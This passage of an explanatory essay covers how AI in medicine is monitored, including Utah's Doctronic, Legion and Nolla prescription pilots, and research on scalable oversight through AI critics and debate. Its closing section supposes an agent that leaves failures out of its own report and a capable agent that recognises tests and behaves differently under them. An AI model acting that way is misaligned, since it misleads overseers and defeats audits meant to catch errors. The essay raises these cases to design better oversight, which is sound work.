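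If physicians usually agree with the AI, it's hard to tell whether they are checking a good AI carefully or a bad one carelessly. It would help to have physicians decide some cases before they see the AI's recommendation, or to plant bad recommendations among the real ones, but the agreement's review protocol requires neither. In addition, the reviewers work for Doctronic.

In another Utah pilot, by a company called Legion, the Utah Department of Commerce requires physicians to agree with the AI more than 98% of the time for the first 250 requests and more than 99% for the next 1,000. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the state's medical board, reports that Doctronic's reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as with each other. If physicians generally agree with each other about 91% of the time, even an excellent physician would fail Legion's test. An AI could pass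 it more easily if its reviewers habitually deferred to it.

In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. It objected that the state had not consulted it, and warned that patients who keep renewing prescriptions without an assessment could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Such harm would be hard to detect in a monthly sample. KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?* reports that the state declined to end the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that Doctronic would have to demonstrate consistent safety before moving to phase two.

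An early update, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, said that nobody had reported a serious safety incident in about three months, but that there was no robust evidence of benefit yet. In August 2026 the pilot was still in phase one, with physicians reviewing every decision, and the state had started an independent review. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will sample only 10% of cases in phase two, but the agreement requires physicians to review them all. Reviewing fewer cases would leave more uncertainty about the error rate. Finding no errors in 100 patients would suggest a rate of no more than about 3%, compared with 0.3% for 1,000.

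Utah has since gone further with a pilot by Nolla Health, which started in autumn 2026 and lets AI issue first-time prescriptions for acne creams and similar treatments. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that physicians will approve prescriptions in advance for the first 100 patients, review them daily after the fact for the next 500, and then check a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from pre-approved treatments, and the pilot excludes severe acne. These restrictions limit the harm from a missed error, which may be a better reason to reduce checking than a high agreement rate.

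### Who should monitor medical AI

In Utah the company's own physicians do most of the monitoring, under state supervision. Most medical AI is monitored less once it is in use. Price (2026), in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI*, argues that this is a mistake because an AI's performance varies between hospitals and over time. For example, programs that predict sepsis became much less accurate when the coronavirus pandemic changed who was in hospital. Software updates can also introduce errors, so a clean audit of last year's version may be weak evidence that the current one works well.

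No one is well placed to notice these changes. A doctor sees too few cases, and the manufacturer may not see how the AI performs on a particular ward. The FDA mostly learns about individual incidents that someone has noticed and reported, and Cohen (2025) found its reporting system insufficient for judging whether AI devices are safe. A hospital could track its own results, but Price notes that insurers rarely pay for this. Poorer hospitals may be unable to afford it, and richer ones have little to gain from sharing what they find.

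Price would have the FDA set standards for measuring performance in practice, and have hospitals and developers collect and share the data. Medicare and Medicaid, the large public insurance programmes, could make payment for the use of AI conditional on reporting. Price also wants hospitals to share what works, such as a change in staffing that helped nurses respond to alerts, so that others can learn from successes as well as failures.

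Cost is a serious obstacle. Price cites an estimate of $90,000 to validate one kidney program and fit it into a hospital's work. At that rate, a hospital with 20 AI programs would need $1.8 million, before any continuing checks. Hospitals could reduce this by sharing results, but only partly, since a program that works in one hospital may fail in another.

Monitoring the AI alone would also miss changes in its users, who could become less likely to notice its errors even if its accuracy stayed the same. Sánchez therefore recommends measuring how clinicians perform both with and without AI. A hospital could get part of that information from planted errors and collect it along with the data Price wants.

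### Scalable oversight in AI safety research

All the methods so far rely on someone eventually being able to tell whether the AI was right. A specialist can review the scan, or a biopsy can settle the diagnosis. AI safety researchers also worry about work that no person can judge reliably, such as a very long computer program or a scientific argument beyond the reviewer's understanding. They call the search for ways to supervise such work scalable oversight. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) used the term for the problem of supervising an AI when a full evaluation takes too much time or money to do often.

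Much of this research uses AI to help people judge AI. In AI-assisted critique, a model points out possible flaws in an answer, and a person decides whether they are real. This can work if confirming a flaw is easier than finding it. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) found that people noticed about 50% more flaws in summaries when they had a model's critiques. It also found that models sometimes failed to mention flaws they could detect when asked in another way, so an answer could be flawed even if the critique mentioned no problems.

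*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) compared reviews of computer code by an AI critic, by paid human reviewers, and by people working with the critic. The critic caught more bugs than the paid reviewers but also reported some that did not exist. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false bugs. They helped mainly by rejecting false alarms, which suits human reviewers better than watching for rare errors.

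In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person judges between them. Proponents hope that a false argument will be hard to defend when an equally capable opponent tries to expose it. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had people answer questions about stories they could not read. The AI debaters could read the stories and quote from them, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. Judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% with no help.

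Debate can also help people judge questions on which they already have opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), participants judged claims about COVID-19. Those who saw two AI advisers argue opposite sides were about 10% more accurate than those who consulted a single adviser.

A judge who is right 88% of the time may still be a poor supervisor for an AI that is right 97% of the time. If that judge had the final say in 10,000 cases and did no better than in the experiment, the judge would make 1,200 errors, compared with 300 if everyone accepted the AI's answers. Debate would be more useful if it helped the judge identify the AI's 300 errors, but an experiment in which one debater always argues for a wrong answer doesn't measure that.

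How much people rely on an AI assistant also depends on what it shows them. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) gave people an AI assistant for checking facts. Showing its verdict, explanation and confidence led people to over-rely on it, while showing only the evidence it had found led to more appropriate trust. This agrees with clinical research, where explanations have helped most when people could compare them with something else.

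### What carries over from care

Medicine's most useful contribution to this research may be its experience of measuring how well people check. Clinical researchers have planted errors in prescriptions, scans and diagnostic advice, and counted how many of them clinicians caught. AI developers can run the same test on people who review the work of AI agents, which are AIs that carry out tasks over many steps. Developers can also audit a random sample of finished tasks, and the limit of 3/n applies to these tasks as it does to prescriptions.

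In clinical trials with planted errors, the clinician usually has access to the evidence of the error, such as a wrong dose on the screen or a scan that contradicts the AI. But an AI agent may work for hours and then write its own report, and a person who reads only that report can't catch a problem it omits.

Suppose a hospital uses an agent to prepare a patient's discharge summary. The agent can't open the latest blood results and doesn't mention this in the summary. A doctor could read every sentence, find each one correct and still send the patient home with a dangerous potassium level. An AI critic or a debate between AI systems might not help either if those systems saw only the summary. They would need a separate record of which files the agent had tried to open, kept by software the agent could not edit.

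Audits of agents also assume that a system behaves the same way in tests as in real work, which is a safer assumption for ordinary medical software. A mammography program gives the same result for an image whether or not anyone is testing it. A more capable agent may recognise a test and behave differently during it, in which case 3,000 error-free test cases would not show that its error rate in real work is low. Auditing a random sample of real tasks after the agent has finished them would avoid much of this problem, because nothing about those tasks would mark them as tests.
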